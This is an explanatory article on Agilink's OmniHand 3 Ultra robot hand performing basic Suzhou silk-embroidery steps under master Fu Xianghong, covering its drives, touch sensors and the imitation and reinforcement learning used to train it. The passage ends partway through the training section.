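# Agilink's OmniHand 3 Ultra robot hand and silk embroidery

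## What Agilink showed and what silk embroidery involves

The Chinese company Agilink makes the OmniHand 3 Ultra, a robot hand with roughly human proportions. On 30 September 2026, Agilink released a film in which the hand performs steps of Suzhou embroidery, a tradition from the area around the Chinese city of Suzhou in which embroiderers stitch silk thread onto silk fabric by hand. A master embroiderer, Fu Xianghong, guided the work. Agilink issued a press release the same day, and within ten days news sites had run the story in English, Russian and Ukrainian.

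The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) published the most detailed description of the film, *机器人“拜师”苏绣！最细的活，最硬的考题* (2026), around noon that day. In the film, the hand pinches an embroidery needle and passes a fine thread through the eye. Its fingers move among the silk threads as the needle rises and falls. Then the camera closes in on a piece of Suzhou embroidery that the hand and its teacher are both stitching. According to 智东西, all of this is live footage, with no computer animation. If so, a physical hand made these movements, though that would not establish how many attempts each one took.

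The outlet lists six steps: mounting the fabric on a frame, splitting the silk, threading the needle, twisting the thread, lifting the thread, and joint stitching, in which the robot hand and the master work on the same piece. In its press release, published by Thailand Business News as *Chinese robot hand learns Suzhou embroidery as AGILINK surpasses 15,000 dexterous hands* (2026), Agilink credits Fu with teaching the hand to separate silk threads, thread a needle, stretch fabric on a hoop and stitch. Agilink calls these techniques "foundational", which is fair, because the steps are elementary handwork, some of it shared with a teacher. Neither list includes a picture finished by the robot alone.

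Some foreign coverage claimed more than Agilink did. Kardoudi (2026), in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*, published in the technology magazine New Atlas on 6 October, kept close to Agilink's list. Two days later, the Russian newspaper Российская газета published *Китайский робот впервые в мире сделал вышивку тончайшей шелковой нитью* (2026), which claims a world first in its headline and says the robot has mastered the craft and passed every test. It describes dividing one silk thread into 16 finer ones as a key stage of the robot's lessons, but leaves out that, according to 智东西, the hand made only the first two or three divisions by itself. On 9 October, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал went further in the headline of *Китайських роботів навчили робити те, що навіть для людей є майже неможливим* (2026), which says that Chinese robots have learned to do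 something almost impossible even for people, although embroiderers in Suzhou do it for a living.

Agilink introduces Fu as a "master craftswoman" and an "inheritor" of Suzhou embroidery. "Inheritor" is the usual English translation of 传承人, a Chinese heritage term for someone who carries on a traditional craft and passes it to others. Deng (2024), in *Following the patterns of history*, profiled a Suzhou embroiderer of the same name for the newspaper China Daily, very probably the same woman. She was 59 at the time and made large pictures as well as things for everyday use, including silk phone bags, clothes, floor screens and furniture. A set of wedding clothes for her daughter and grandchildren took her several years. Deng reports that she learned the craft from her family and that the needle was her favourite toy as a child. She specialises in flowers and birds. By 2024 she had a team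 of about 20 experienced embroiderers, and her daughter was following her into the craft. Years of staring at fine detail had affected her eyesight, and she stitched more slowly than she had when young.

### The company behind the hand

Agilink (临界点 in Chinese, "critical point") began as the hand division of AgiBot, a Chinese robotics company, and became a separate company in January 2026. Its chief executive, Qiao Tianjie, has said it split from AgiBot because a separate company can raise its own money, attract more people and spread its research costs over customers across the industry, as 蒋 (2026) reported in *临界点的“成人礼”* for the business outlet Caijing. The two firms remain close, since AgiBot still places 60 to 70 per cent of Agilink's orders. 投中网's *临界点完成近 10 亿元融资* (2026), a report from a Chinese venture-capital news site, put Agilink's value at over $1 billion in June, after a funding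 round of nearly 1 billion yuan. Agilink had by then raised money four times in its five months as a separate company.

Reports differ on whether Agilink had shipped or produced more than 15,000 hands by the autumn. In the headline of its September press release, Agilink said it had "shipped" more than 15,000 dexterous hands, which have several fingers that move separately, unlike a two-jawed gripper. A month later, 蒋 wrote that Agilink had mass-produced more than 15,000 hands in the year to October, and *灵巧手进厂“打工”了* (2026), a report by 紫牛新闻, a news service in Jiangsu province, also describes them as produced. The same round number appearing a month apart looks more like one count described in two ways, though both claims could be true.

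蒋 calculates that Agilink's output equals nearly 80 per cent of the dexterous hands that all Chinese makers shipped in 2025. Because this compares hands made with hands shipped, Agilink's market share would be below that figure if some of its hands had not yet shipped.

Agilink also sells simpler hands, so its production figure of 15,000 should not be read as a count of the hand in the film. Engineers usually rank hands by their active degrees of freedom, which are independent movements that each have their own motor. Bending a finger at one joint can be one, and swinging the same finger sideways another. The OmniHand 3 Ultra has 21. Qiao told reporters in October that hands with more than 20 were not yet reliable enough for industrial use, and 蒋 describes the company's high-end flagships more as a way to explore the technology than as the models it is now deploying in large numbers. The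 production figure is therefore evidence that Agilink can manufacture hands, but it is very little evidence about this hand and none about embroidery.

### Silk, needle and frame

Suzhou lies in Jiangsu province, west of Shanghai, in old silk country. Fu remembers when families commonly raised silkworms and ran embroidery workshops at home. Many women then earned more than their husbands, she told Deng. Kardoudi says the craft is more than 2,500 years old. *A Study and Design on the Innovative Service System* (Liao, 2012), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano about embroidery in Suzhou's Zhenhu district, places Suzhou embroidery first among China's four famous embroideries. The others come from Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Zhenhu alone makes about eighty per cent of all Suzhou embroidery, according to *苏绣*, an entry in the online Chinese dictionary 汉典. China's State Council put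 the craft on the first national list of intangible cultural heritage on 20 May 2006.

To make a stitch, an embroiderer brings a threaded needle up through a piece of stretched silk and takes it down again a short distance away, leaving a short line of coloured thread on the surface. Many such lines, side by side, make a petal or a feather. Deng lists the usual subjects as landscapes, calligraphy, flowers, birds, insects, cats and Buddhist deities. Several of these call for fur, plumage or soft shading, for which the thickness of the thread matters.

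A silk embroidery thread is a bundle of much finer filaments. If it is stitched whole, it makes a line with a visible edge, and two neighbouring colours meet at a border. Finer strands lie flatter and let the embroiderer set several shades so close together that the eye blends them. She therefore first divides the thread by hand, which is called silk splitting. In Fu's lesson for the robot, one thread becomes 2 strands, then 4, then 8, then 16. Each final strand has a sixteenth of the silk and is about a quarter as wide as the original thread, provided that the filaments pack together as closely as before, because cross-sectional area grows with the square of width.

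Sixteen strands is apparently far below the limit. In a programme made with a second-generation artisan in Suzhou, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes embroiderers who split threads into hundreds of strands with only their fingernails. According to the programme, some pieces take months and others years, and a single mistake can mean starting again.

Silk embroidery starts with mounting the fabric, because every stitch pulls on it and slack silk would pucker. The embroiderer fixes the silk to a frame, smooths it and laces it tight with cord. She then splits the thread to get a strand of the right thickness before threading the needle. 智东西 next lists two smaller skills, twisting (rolling the thread between the pads of two fingers) and lifting (picking up a thread with some fingers while the others stay still). Stitching comes last and goes on for months. Any embroidered picture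 also requires drawing the design and choosing the colours, but the robot's lessons include neither.

How long a person needs to learn all this depends on what counts as learning it. China Bound's *Threads of change*, a July 2026 article about the craft as a modern industry, describes workshops for visitors to Suzhou. Beginners struggle to thread their needles and keep their stitches even, yet many finish a bookmark or hand-held fan in one session. The article also mentions about 100 young trainees from Jinzhou, in north-east China, who came to Suzhou for an intensive course. They started with the foundational stitches and moved gradually towards design. Fu has far more experience, having used a needle since early childhood and practised throughout her working life. The robot's lessons are within what visitors learn in a workshop and trainees learn in their first weeks, as people also begin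 by threading a needle.

### What machines already do

Machines have embroidered since the nineteenth century, so machine stitching is not what is new in Agilink's film. In a modern computer-controlled embroidery machine, a rigid bar moves the needle up and down in one place. A motorised frame shifts the fabric beneath it, by up to a few millimetres at a time, according to a file that lists the position of every stitch. A thread from a spool above locks together in the cloth with a second thread from a bobbin below. Such a machine makes hundreds of stitches a minute and can repeat the same design all day. Nothing in the reports on the OmniHand 3 Ultra suggests that it could match that output.

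An embroidery machine is fast because people remove nearly every uncertainty before it starts. They clamp the fabric in the frame, convert the picture into stitch positions, choose a strong, even thread, and lead it through the guides to the needle. The machine then has to detect little about the thread except whether it has snapped. Mounting fabric and threading needles, two of the steps that Fu taught the robot, are therefore among the jobs people still do by hand in machine embroidery. Silk splitting is rarely needed because the machine uses the thread as it comes off the spool.

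Fingers have no such guides. A strand of silk between two fingertips can slip, twist, fray or stick, and its free end moves in the lightest draught. Roboticists call thread and cloth deformable objects because they change shape when handled. A rigid object such as a screw is much easier to track because six numbers describe where it is, three for position and three for orientation, and they remain accurate as long as the grip holds. A thread can't be described so briefly because each part of it can bend separately, and a robot that has just located the thread may change its shape by touching it. According to 智东西, too firm a grip alters the state of the material, and too loose a grip loses it.

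*A Versatile Underactuated Robotic Hand for Cloth Manipulation*, a robotics paper, addresses the same problem with fewer motors. According to the paper, simple grippers are a poor choice for cloth because they save on hardware but leave the control software to cope with the fabric's complicated behaviour. The designers built a hand that resembles a human one but is underactuated, meaning that it has fewer motors than movements, and they added suction to hold the cloth. They wanted it to do jobs that normally require a hand with many degrees of freedom and elaborate control. Agilink chose the more expensive approach, with a motor for each of 21 movements. Suction may well be better for picking up a shirt, but it seems unlikely to help anyone split a silk thread.

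The software has to differ as well. An embroidery machine can follow a preset list of positions because the locations of the needle, fabric and frame are known in advance. A hand that holds a loose strand needs a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings into movements. The policy repeatedly takes the latest readings from the cameras and touch sensors and produces the next small motion of the fingers. Российская газета draws the same contrast with industrial robots, which mostly repeat their movements on predictable objects. 智东西 points out that many embroidery movements can't be reduced to one fixed path because the needle, thread and silk all shift during the work.

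## The hand's joints, motors and touch sensors

To correct its grip as the silk shifts, a robot needs fingers that move separately and press lightly, and sensors that register the thread between them. Agilink's film shows a human-sized hand with such fingers and sensors, but the company did not name the exact model. OmniHand 3 Ultra appears to be the name of a family, and the hand in the film is probably the Ultra-M, which Agilink launched on 2 June 2026 at the ICRA robotics conference in Vienna. Robots Asia's *AgiBot OmniHand Series*, a reseller's guide, also lists an Ultra-T, which AgiBot announced in April 2026 and whose motors pull on cables to bend the fingers. 智东西 describes the hand in the film as direct drive throughout, so it has no such cables. *Силикон, оптика и 300 датчиков* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, also links to Agilink's Ultra-M page for the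 hand's specifications.

### Size, strength and precision

The hand reportedly weighs 630 g and measures 189.5 × 88.5 × 40 mm, close to the length and width of an adult man's hand. It opens and closes in about 0.3 seconds. According to Российская газета, it can hold 3 kg steadily and lift 8 kg for a short time. These figures come from Agilink. Strength and speed hardly matter for embroidery, because the needle weighs a fraction of a gram and the fingers can move slowly.

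Precision matters much more. Antipov gives the hand's repeatability, meaning how closely a fingertip returns to the same point when it repeats a movement, as up to ±0.2 mm, which is more than the width of the needle's eye. Its accuracy could be worse, because a finger can repeatedly return to within 0.2 mm of a spot that is itself a millimetre from the target. Even so, this repeatability is mechanically demanding. If the fingertip is 80 mm from the knuckle, 0.2 mm at the tip corresponds to a turn of only 0.14 degrees at the joint.

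智东西 and Antipov list 21 active degrees of freedom for the hand, while other published specifications list 20. The hand may have been revised, or the sources may count differently. A difference of one joint is unlikely to determine whether a hand can split silk.

### How the motors move the fingers

Agilink puts the motors at the joints and calls this direct drive. Strictly, the term means a motor without a gearbox, but hand makers use it more loosely. *MM-Hand* (2026), a paper on a tendon-driven hand, describes direct-drive hands as containing both motors and reducers, which are small gearboxes that reduce speed and increase force. With or without a gearbox, the force travels only a short distance from the motor to the joint. Because a motor's torque is proportional to its current, the controller can produce a light squeeze by supplying a small current. It can also estimate from the current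 how hard the finger is pressing, provided that friction in the gears is low. *MCR-Bionic Hand* (2026), a paper on another hand design, attributes the fast control of direct drive to the short path between motor and joint and to sensors at the joint.

The drawbacks come from packing about 20 motors into a hand. 向 (2026), in *WRC 上，我们看到的关于灵巧手的真相*, a report from the World Robot Conference for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, traces them all to the motors. Having many motors makes the hand bulky, working hard in a small space makes them hot, and stronger ones are larger and heavier. A motor that holds a grip without moving does no mechanical work, so all the electrical power it draws turns into heat, which grows with the square of the current. Lifting 8 kg instead of 3 kg takes about 2.7 times the torque and produces about seven times the heat, which may be why the OmniHand 3 Ultra can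 lift 8 kg only briefly. 靖 (2026), in *直击WRC2026｜灵巧手新品密集发布，传递出什么信号？*, written for Caijing at the same conference, calls heat the obstacle direct drive must overcome, because a lighter and more compact hand has less room for cooling.

The sources seem to disagree about how well hands with motors inside them withstand impacts. *MM-Hand* lists poor impact resistance among their faults. 向 reports that several makers now build backdrivable joints, which an outside force can push backwards, so a finger yields when it hits something instead of jamming. Gears probably explain most of the difference. A gearbox multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning core, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio, so a 10:1 gearbox makes it 100 times larger and a 100:1 gearbox 10,000 times. A finger with the 100:1 gearbox will hardly yield, so its gear teeth bear the force of the impact.

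A tendon-driven hand keeps its motors in the forearm or wrist, where they have more space and heat is easier to control. Each motor winds in a cable that runs over pulleys or through a sheath and bends a joint, much as human forearm muscles do. This allows slim, light fingers. But a cable can only pull, so a joint powered in both directions needs either two motors or a closed loop of cable. *PHD-Hand* (2026) notes that these loops tend to slacken, and lists fraying cables, slipping knots and drifting tension as other common problems. The hand's designers use linkages, which gives them a reason to emphasize the faults of tendons. 向, who is not promoting a hand, instead lists friction, deformation, lost force and creep, the slow stretching of a material under load.

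Friction along the cable is a particular nuisance for delicate work. The pull that reaches the finger shrinks exponentially with the total angle through which the cable bends:

pull at the finger = pull at the motor × e^(−μθ)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction and θ the total bend in radians. With μ at 0.1 and a total bend of half a turn, the finger receives 73 per cent of the pull. Moving the wrist changes the cable's path and therefore the loss. Software can compensate for part of the loss. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites a learned model that predicted tendon forces to within 3 per cent of the motor's maximum and improved fingertip tracking on real fingers by 50 per cent.

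In a linkage drive, the motor moves a rigid bar, and the bar moves one or more finger joints. Bars don't fray or go slack. *Experimental Characterization of Fingertip Trajectory following* (2025), a study of a linkage-driven finger, reports that the fingers can be nearly as slim as tendon-driven ones and that the motor positions exactly determine the fingertip's position. But according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a linkage hand typically has only 6 active degrees of freedom out of 11 or 12, so one motor curls several joints together in a fixed pattern. Hard collisions can also damage the gears, and the parts can have backlash, or play between them, according to *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025), a comparison of human and robot hands. One degree of play at a knuckle moves a fingertip 80 mm away by 1.4 mm.

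Many hybrid hands released in 2026 use tendons to curl the fingers with force, and motors or linkages in the palm to move them sideways. The phone maker Xiaomi designed a hybrid hand with 21 degrees of freedom and 26 motors after analysing 1,827 written procedures for factory work.

Direct drive seems a sensible choice for embroidery. The forces are tiny, so heat and limited strength matter less than they would in a warehouse, and setting a light force at each joint separately helps. It is harder to tell whether direct drive is the best choice, because a good tendon-driven hand might manage the same steps. Agilink could test this by having the Ultra-T try them with the same needle and thread.

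### How a fingertip feels a thread

Each fingertip of the OmniHand 3 Ultra has a visuotactile sensor, which uses a small camera to detect touch. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of touch in robot learning, describes camera-based sensors as one of the two dominant types in the systems it covers. The best-known family is GelSight, which 7 of the survey's 15 camera-based methods use.

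The outside of such a sensor is a soft, opaque skin, usually of silicone or a similar rubber. When the fingertip presses on a thread, the skin dents around it. Lamps inside the fingertip light the back of the skin, and the camera photographs it. Software then compares the picture with one of the skin at rest. Sloping skin reflects light differently from flat skin, so if the lamps shine from several directions, the software can calculate the slope at each point and combine the slopes into a relief map of the contact. Many designs also have dots on the inside of the skin, which shift in the picture when an object drags the skin sideways.

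To convert the shapes and shifts the camera measures into forces, engineers press the sensor with known forces, record the pictures and fit a model, often a neural network, that links the pictures to the forces. The software can then estimate how hard an object presses on the skin and pulls along it. Российская газета says the OmniHand's fingertip sensors measure force in three dimensions, which would cover the pressing force and both sideways directions.

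The sideways force decides whether a grip holds. At each fingertip, the object stays put as long as

sideways force ≤ μ × pressing force

where μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and object. Suppose that two fingertips pinch a thread, that a pull of 0.1 newtons (about the weight of 10 g) acts along it, and that μ is 0.3. Each fingertip resists half the pull, 0.05 newtons, so each must press with at least 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.17 newtons. If the thread turns out to be more slippery and μ is only 0.2, the minimum rises to 0.25 newtons, and the old grip fails although nobody has pulled any harder. The hand could squeeze with 2 newtons from the start to be safe, but it would then flatten the strand, and it could no longer let the thread slide or turn when the work requires it.

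The controller rarely has a value for μ in advance, but the pictures can show when an object is starting to slip. Pressure is usually lowest at the rim of a contact, so the rim starts to slide while the middle still sticks, and the dots in the two places stop moving together. Software that detects this can tighten the grip before the object slips free. Antipov says that changes in the OmniHand sensor's image show where the pressure is and whether the material has begun to slip. This method is harder to use with thread, which touches the skin along a narrow strip and leaves few dots to compare.

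The fingertip sensor has a published spatial resolution of 0.04 mm, while Российская газета gives 0.08 mm as the smallest deformation it registers. These figures may well describe different quantities rather than contradict each other. Spatial resolution is the smallest distance between two points on the skin that the sensor can distinguish, whereas the smallest deformation could be the depth of the shallowest dent it can detect. A camera with many pixels trained on a small patch of skin can easily resolve finer differences across the surface than in depth.

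If that reading is right, depth is the tighter limit for silk. Splitting a thread 0.3 mm wide into 16 would give strands about 0.075 mm wide, at the limit of what the sensor could detect. A single silk filament, roughly 0.01 mm wide, would make too shallow a dent to detect. The cameras outside the hand might still pick out such strands if the fingers don't hide them.

Antipov also reports that the fingertip sensors measure forces of up to 30 newtons. The thread in the example needs about half of one per cent of that, so the smallest force that the sensors can distinguish would be more useful to know. AgiBot's specification sheet for a simpler OmniHand (2026) gives a range of 20 newtons in steps of 0.1. Such a sensor could not reliably distinguish a grip of 0.17 newtons from one of 0.25, which in the example is the difference between dropping the thread and holding it.

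The finger pads and palm also have about 300 touch-sensing points. If these cover an area of about 80 by 80 mm, they are 4 to 5 mm apart, about a hundred times coarser than at the fingertips. That is fine enough to detect whether the palm lies flat on a piece of silk, but far too coarse to locate a strand.

### Other ways to sense touch

Most robot hands have touch sensors without cameras. In a resistive sensor, pressure changes the electrical resistance of a soft material. These sensors are thin and cheap, and 向 found they were the most widely used type, with one company fitting 1,900 sensing points to a single hand. But many of them measure only the pressing force. *TacO* (2026), a benchmark of touch sensors for handling objects, includes one of these, with a grid of 12 by 32 points. It could map where a thread lies, but it can't measure the sideways force in the friction condition.

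A capacitive sensor has two small plates with a soft layer between them. Pressure changes the gap between the plates, which changes how much electrical charge they can store. According to *DexSkin* (2025), a paper on a capacitive robot skin, these sensors are very sensitive and use little power, but many require chip-industry manufacturing methods. They can also detect an object just before contact, which might help a finger approach a loose strand without overshooting it.

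Magnetic sensors come closer to what handling a thread requires. A magnet, or a powder of magnetic particles, sits in the soft skin, and a chip underneath measures how the magnetic field changes when the skin moves. Each unit can measure force in all three dimensions. The Chinese company PaXini says its magnetic sensors are precise to 0.01 newtons, which is fine enough for the grip in the example. However, *TacO* notes that magnetic sensors locate a contact less precisely than a camera does.

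*A Precise Real-Time Force-Aware Grasping System for Robust Aerial Manipulation* (2026), a paper about grasping with drones, says that camera-based touch sensors often take fewer readings per second and need more computing, which makes them less suitable for fine work in real time. Its designers built a magnetic sensor, so they aren't neutral, but a simple calculation supports the point. The sensors they compare take between 50 and 1,000 readings a second. A thread slipping at 10 mm a second moves 0.2 mm between readings at the lowest rate and 0.01 mm at the highest. For silk, a camera in the fingertip is probably right for finding the strand, and a faster sensor would be better at detecting when it slips.

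Changing the sensor also affects the software. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) is based on the observation that similar contacts can produce very different data in different sensors. A policy trained on camera images of dented skin can't simply switch to magnetic readings, so a company's training data is partly tied to the type of sensor it chooses for the fingertips.

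The best evidence that touch is worth this trouble comes from grasping. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) presents a hand that senses touch over 70 per cent of its surface, at a resolution of 0.1 mm. In 600 trials with real objects, the hand did significantly better than versions that didn't use touch. These results make it plausible that touch also helps with thread, which fingers often hide from outside cameras, but they don't show how much.

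### Comparable hands

Agilink is one of several companies that sell hands of this type. The closest match is the Revo 3 from BrainCo, a Hangzhou company better known for brain-computer interfaces and prosthetic hands. The Revo 3 has 21 active degrees of freedom, direct drive and camera-based sensors in the fingertips. index.vn's *BrainCo unveils Revo 3 robot hand signaling progress toward brain machine integration* describes promotional demonstrations in which the hand pulled string into a five-pointed star, cut paper and, as one of a pair, twisted a Rubik's cube. The string demonstration is the closest to embroidery because string also deforms when handled, though it is far thicker and stronger than split silk.

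*MIDAS Hand* (2026), a paper on a low-cost research hand, compares several other hands, including the Sharpa Wave, which costs about $50,000 and weighs about twice as much as Agilink's hand. The Wuji Hand costs about $16,000 and weighs less than 600 g, but has no touch sensors. The table also includes the Prima 1, which the Chinese company Xynova showed in August, and the simpler OmniHand 2025, whose specifications come from AgiBot's *OmniHand O10*.

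| Hand | Drive | Active degrees of freedom | Weight | Touch sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniHand 3 Ultra | Direct | 21 (some sources: 20) | 630 g | Cameras in fingertips, about 300 points in palm |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | Direct | 21 | – | Cameras in fingertips, sensor array across palm |
| Xynova Prima 1 | Direct | 22 | 850 g | Cameras in fingertips as an option |
| Sharpa Wave | Direct | 22 | about 1,300 g | Cameras in fingertips |
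| MIDAS Hand | Direct, with short linkages | 13 | about 700 g | Array of sensing points |
| OmniHand 2025 | Linkage | 10 | up to 550 g | Over 400 points |

Agilink's hand is light for what it contains, but its specifications are otherwise ordinary for its class. The Prima 1, for comparison, can open or close in as little as 0.08 seconds and lift 20 kg. If the OmniHand can do embroidery that the others can't, the reason is more likely to be its training than its joints.

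Makers disagree about which drive is best, and each tends to prefer its own. In *具身智能还差一“手”* (2026), a July article on the Chinese portal Sina, BrainCo's He Xiyujin says the company chose backdrivable direct drive with training in mind. Such joints record movement and contact force together, which suits both learning from human examples and learning by trial and error. PaXini's Lin Tong says direct drive is easy to control but too weak, and recommends linkages because they last. Zhou Jiaqi, whose company 星际光年 mainly makes tendon-driven hands, thinks tendons are far harder to control but could ultimately perform better.

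### Wear and the hands that go to work

At an AgiBot event on 29 October, Agilink's chief executive, Qiao Tianjie, said that industrial users need hands to last anywhere from a hundred-odd thousand cycles to more than a million, 蒋 reports. He said that direct-drive and tendon-driven hands last roughly 100,000, an order of magnitude short. He considers neither design reliable enough yet for deployment, and the OmniHands that Agilink is now deploying use linkages. He had little to gain from this admission, since his company's flagship is a direct-drive hand. His figures describe the two designs in general and are not test results for the hand in the film.

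At the Chimelong theme park in Zhuhai, where the OmniHand 3 entertains visitors, each hand makes more than 10,000 movements a day on average. If every movement counted as a full cycle, a hand would reach 100,000 cycles in about ten days and a million in about 100. This overstates the wear, because waving to a child strains a hand less than lifting a weight, but it fits with Qiao's remark that robot hands used to last only two or three weeks. The title of a 2026 时代财经 article on Tesla's humanoid robot, *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？*, similarly refers to a hand that costs over $6,000 and lasts only six weeks.

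Some makers report that their hands last longer. OYMotion (2025) rates a hand with 6 active degrees of freedom for at least 300,000 uses. Honda reports 450,000 cycles for one of its hands, 24,000 of them while lifting 5 kg. As of August, Xynova's Flex 2, a hybrid, had passed 100,000 cycles in a test that was still running. These numbers are hard to compare because a cycle can be anything from waving an empty hand to gripping a load, and only Honda gives a load.

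Durability partly explains which hands customers buy. Several makers told 向 that linkage hands with six degrees of freedom sell the most, followed by three-fingered hands, while direct-drive hands with around 20 degrees of freedom go mainly to universities and research institutes. One maker, 中科硅纪, aims to be able to make 30,000 hands a year and expects 70 to 80 per cent of them to have six degrees of freedom. Six are enough for the gripping, carrying and loading that make up many factory jobs. A hand with six usually has one motor for each finger and two for the thumb, so it can grip a part firmly but can't move the joints of a finger separately.

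Embroidery requires more than that, at least when the robot follows a human teacher's technique. Zhou Chen, who runs the tendon-hand maker 灵巧智能, argues in the Sina article that a hand needs at least 12 degrees of freedom, and ideally about 20, to hold and adjust any object in space. Lin Tong replies, in effect, that beyond some point extra joints complicate control and can lower the success rate.

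The wear would matter for a robot embroiderer too. A hand that pinched, pulled or released once every five seconds would make 5,760 movements in an eight-hour day and reach 100,000 in about 17 days, while some embroidered pictures take months. Handling silk should wear the gears much less than lifting loads does, so a hand used only for silk might last much longer.

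## How the hand was taught

Agilink has disclosed little about how Fu taught the hand. According to 智东西, the robot made the first two or three divisions of the silk, then Fu demonstrated the rest and worked on them with it. To teach the hand to lift a thread, Agilink combined earlier teleoperation data with reinforcement learning. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly, often to record training examples. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task repeatedly, and a score for success shapes its later attempts.

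智东西 doesn't give the number of demonstrations, the training time or the type of model. It also doesn't identify the parts of the film where the hand moved autonomously, and a teleoperated hand looks the same on film as an autonomous one. Fu's role in the training is unclear too. Kardoudi writes that Agilink asked Fu to train the hand, which could mean that she wore recording equipment, controlled the robot remotely, or showed Agilink's operators how to hold the silk. Working beside the robot would have trained it only if Agilink recorded the session and used the data.

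Agilink has explained its methods more fully for another task, teaching a pair of robot hands to twist a balloon into a dog. *Beyond Dexterity* (Agilink, 2026), a sponsored article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, says the company first collected demonstrations from professional balloon artists and mapped their movements onto the robot hands to produce an initial policy. When the robot began to go wrong, operators corrected it, and Agilink used recordings of these corrections in reinforcement learning. Agilink found that many failures came from losing stable contact with the balloon, even though the sequence of actions was right.

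Balloons and silk both change shape when handled, and too much force ruins either one, so Agilink probably reused much of this method for embroidery. The article gives no success rate for the balloon dog. It also presents the dog and the Ultra-M hand as separate exhibits, so the robot may have made the dog with a different hand.

### Recording a person's movements

To record a demonstration by teleoperation, an operator typically wears a glove that measures how the fingers bend, and the robot hand copies them. A computer stores the robot's sensor readings with the operator's current command many times a second. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup of this kind in which a glove drives the robot hand, a 3D mouse drives the arm, and a foot pedal switches control between the operator and the policy.

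Recording demonstrations can be fairly quick. *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on training dexterous robots with human help, reports that 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole and 60 minutes for handling a cable. At the cable's pace, 200 demonstrations of each of the six embroidery steps would take 12 hours. Silk would probably take longer, because someone would have to replace any strand that frayed or snapped.

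A person can also wear a glove and do the task without a robot. This is cheaper, and the wearer can feel the material through the glove. But the recording is of a human hand, and nobody yet knows whether a robot can make the same movements.

Either way, software has to convert human finger movements into robot ones, which roboticists call retargeting. Human and robot fingers differ in length and in how their joints bend. The simplest method copies each joint angle, with a scale factor *a* and an offset *b*:

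robot angle = *a* × human angle + *b*

A few calibration postures are enough to set *a* and *b* for each joint. The method is fast, but small errors at several joints add up at the fingertip, so a thumb and index finger that meet on the person may miss each other on the robot. The alternative is to match the fingertips by searching for the robot joint angles *q* that minimise

‖*f*(*q*) − *s*·*x*‖²

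Here *f*(*q*) is the position of the robot's fingertip at those angles, *x* is the position of the human fingertip, and *s* adjusts for hand size. According to Yin and colleagues, this method is robust but causes a visible delay at their glove's 120 readings a second, so they copy joint angles for the index, middle and ring fingers and match the fingertip only for the thumb, with an extra term for the direction in which it faces the fingers. The thumb's accuracy matters with silk because a gap of a tenth of a millimetre is enough to lose a split strand.

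### Learning to copy, and why errors grow

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded commands. In its simplest form, the training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

In this formula, oᵢ is the set of sensor readings at recorded moment i, aᵢ is the person's command at that moment, π_θ(oᵢ) is the policy's command for the same readings, and N is the number of recorded moments. The loss is the average squared difference between the policy's commands and the person's. Training adjusts θ, the internal numbers of a neural network, to make this difference small.

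The loss gives a millimetre of error the same weight when the hand is reaching for the frame, where it hardly matters, as at the eye of the needle, where it matters a great deal. Minimising the loss also averages the demonstrations, which can fail when there are two good ways to do something. If half the demonstrations pass a thread to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the path with the smallest loss runs straight into it.

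Newer policies avoid the averaging problem by learning the whole range of good movements. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train one in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*. They start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that other developers have already trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy plans 32 time steps at once and carries out 25 before planning again. That is fine for the marker pens in their experiments, but a strand of silk could slip away before the next plan.

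A more serious problem is that errors tend to compound when the policy runs on its own. Its training data covers few situations beyond those a skilled person got into. Once a small error shifts the thread, the sensor readings differ slightly from every recording, so the next command is likely to be worse, and the hand moves further from the recorded situations.

If the policy made one bad move in 1,000 and could never recover from it, it would spend an average of about 5 moves off course in an attempt of 100 moves and about 19 in an attempt of 200. The number nearly quadruples because every move after an error is also off course. For an error rate ε and T moves, it is roughly εT²/2 as long as errors remain rare. A policy that recovered immediately after each error would average only εT moves off course, or 0.1 and 0.2 in these two cases.

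Embroidery is very vulnerable to this problem. 智东西 points out that each stitch has to start with the thread and fabric as the previous stitch left them. A silk thread also won't return to its place by itself.

### Correcting the robot as it works

The usual remedy is to record what a person does in the situations where the policy fails. This method, called DAgger, dates from 2011. In the version that many robotics teams now use, the policy controls the robot while an operator watches. When the robot seems about to fail, the operator takes over, corrects it and returns control to the policy. The team then adds the correction to the training data and retrains the policy, so that it has examples of recovery as well as smooth work.

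Taking over a robot hand with many joints is awkward because the operator's fingers are rarely in the same pose as the robot's. If the robot copied the glove immediately, its fingers would jump, and the jump would enter the training data as part of the skill. Yin and colleagues start from the robot's current pose and add only the glove's movement since the takeover, so the first command leaves the fingers where they are. Zhu and colleagues instead move the robot back to a pose from before the failure, let the operator match it, and blend the two sets of hand commands over two seconds. Starting from the current pose looks more practical for silk, since moving the joints back won't return a dropped thread to the fingers.

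Operators also make mistakes. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, treats human corrections as mixed in quality because such complex machines are hard to control remotely. A master embroiderer knows how the silk should move but may be clumsy with the controls, and a trained operator has the opposite problem.

Corrections still teach the policy only to copy people. Reinforcement learning uses the outcome of each attempt, often with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and makes the movements that led to success more likely. An error then counts only if it spoils the attempt, which fixes the equal weighting in the imitation loss. Starting from random movements with 20 joints would take far too long, so both teams keep the imitation policy fixed and train a small addition to it:

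action = imitation policy's action + learned correction

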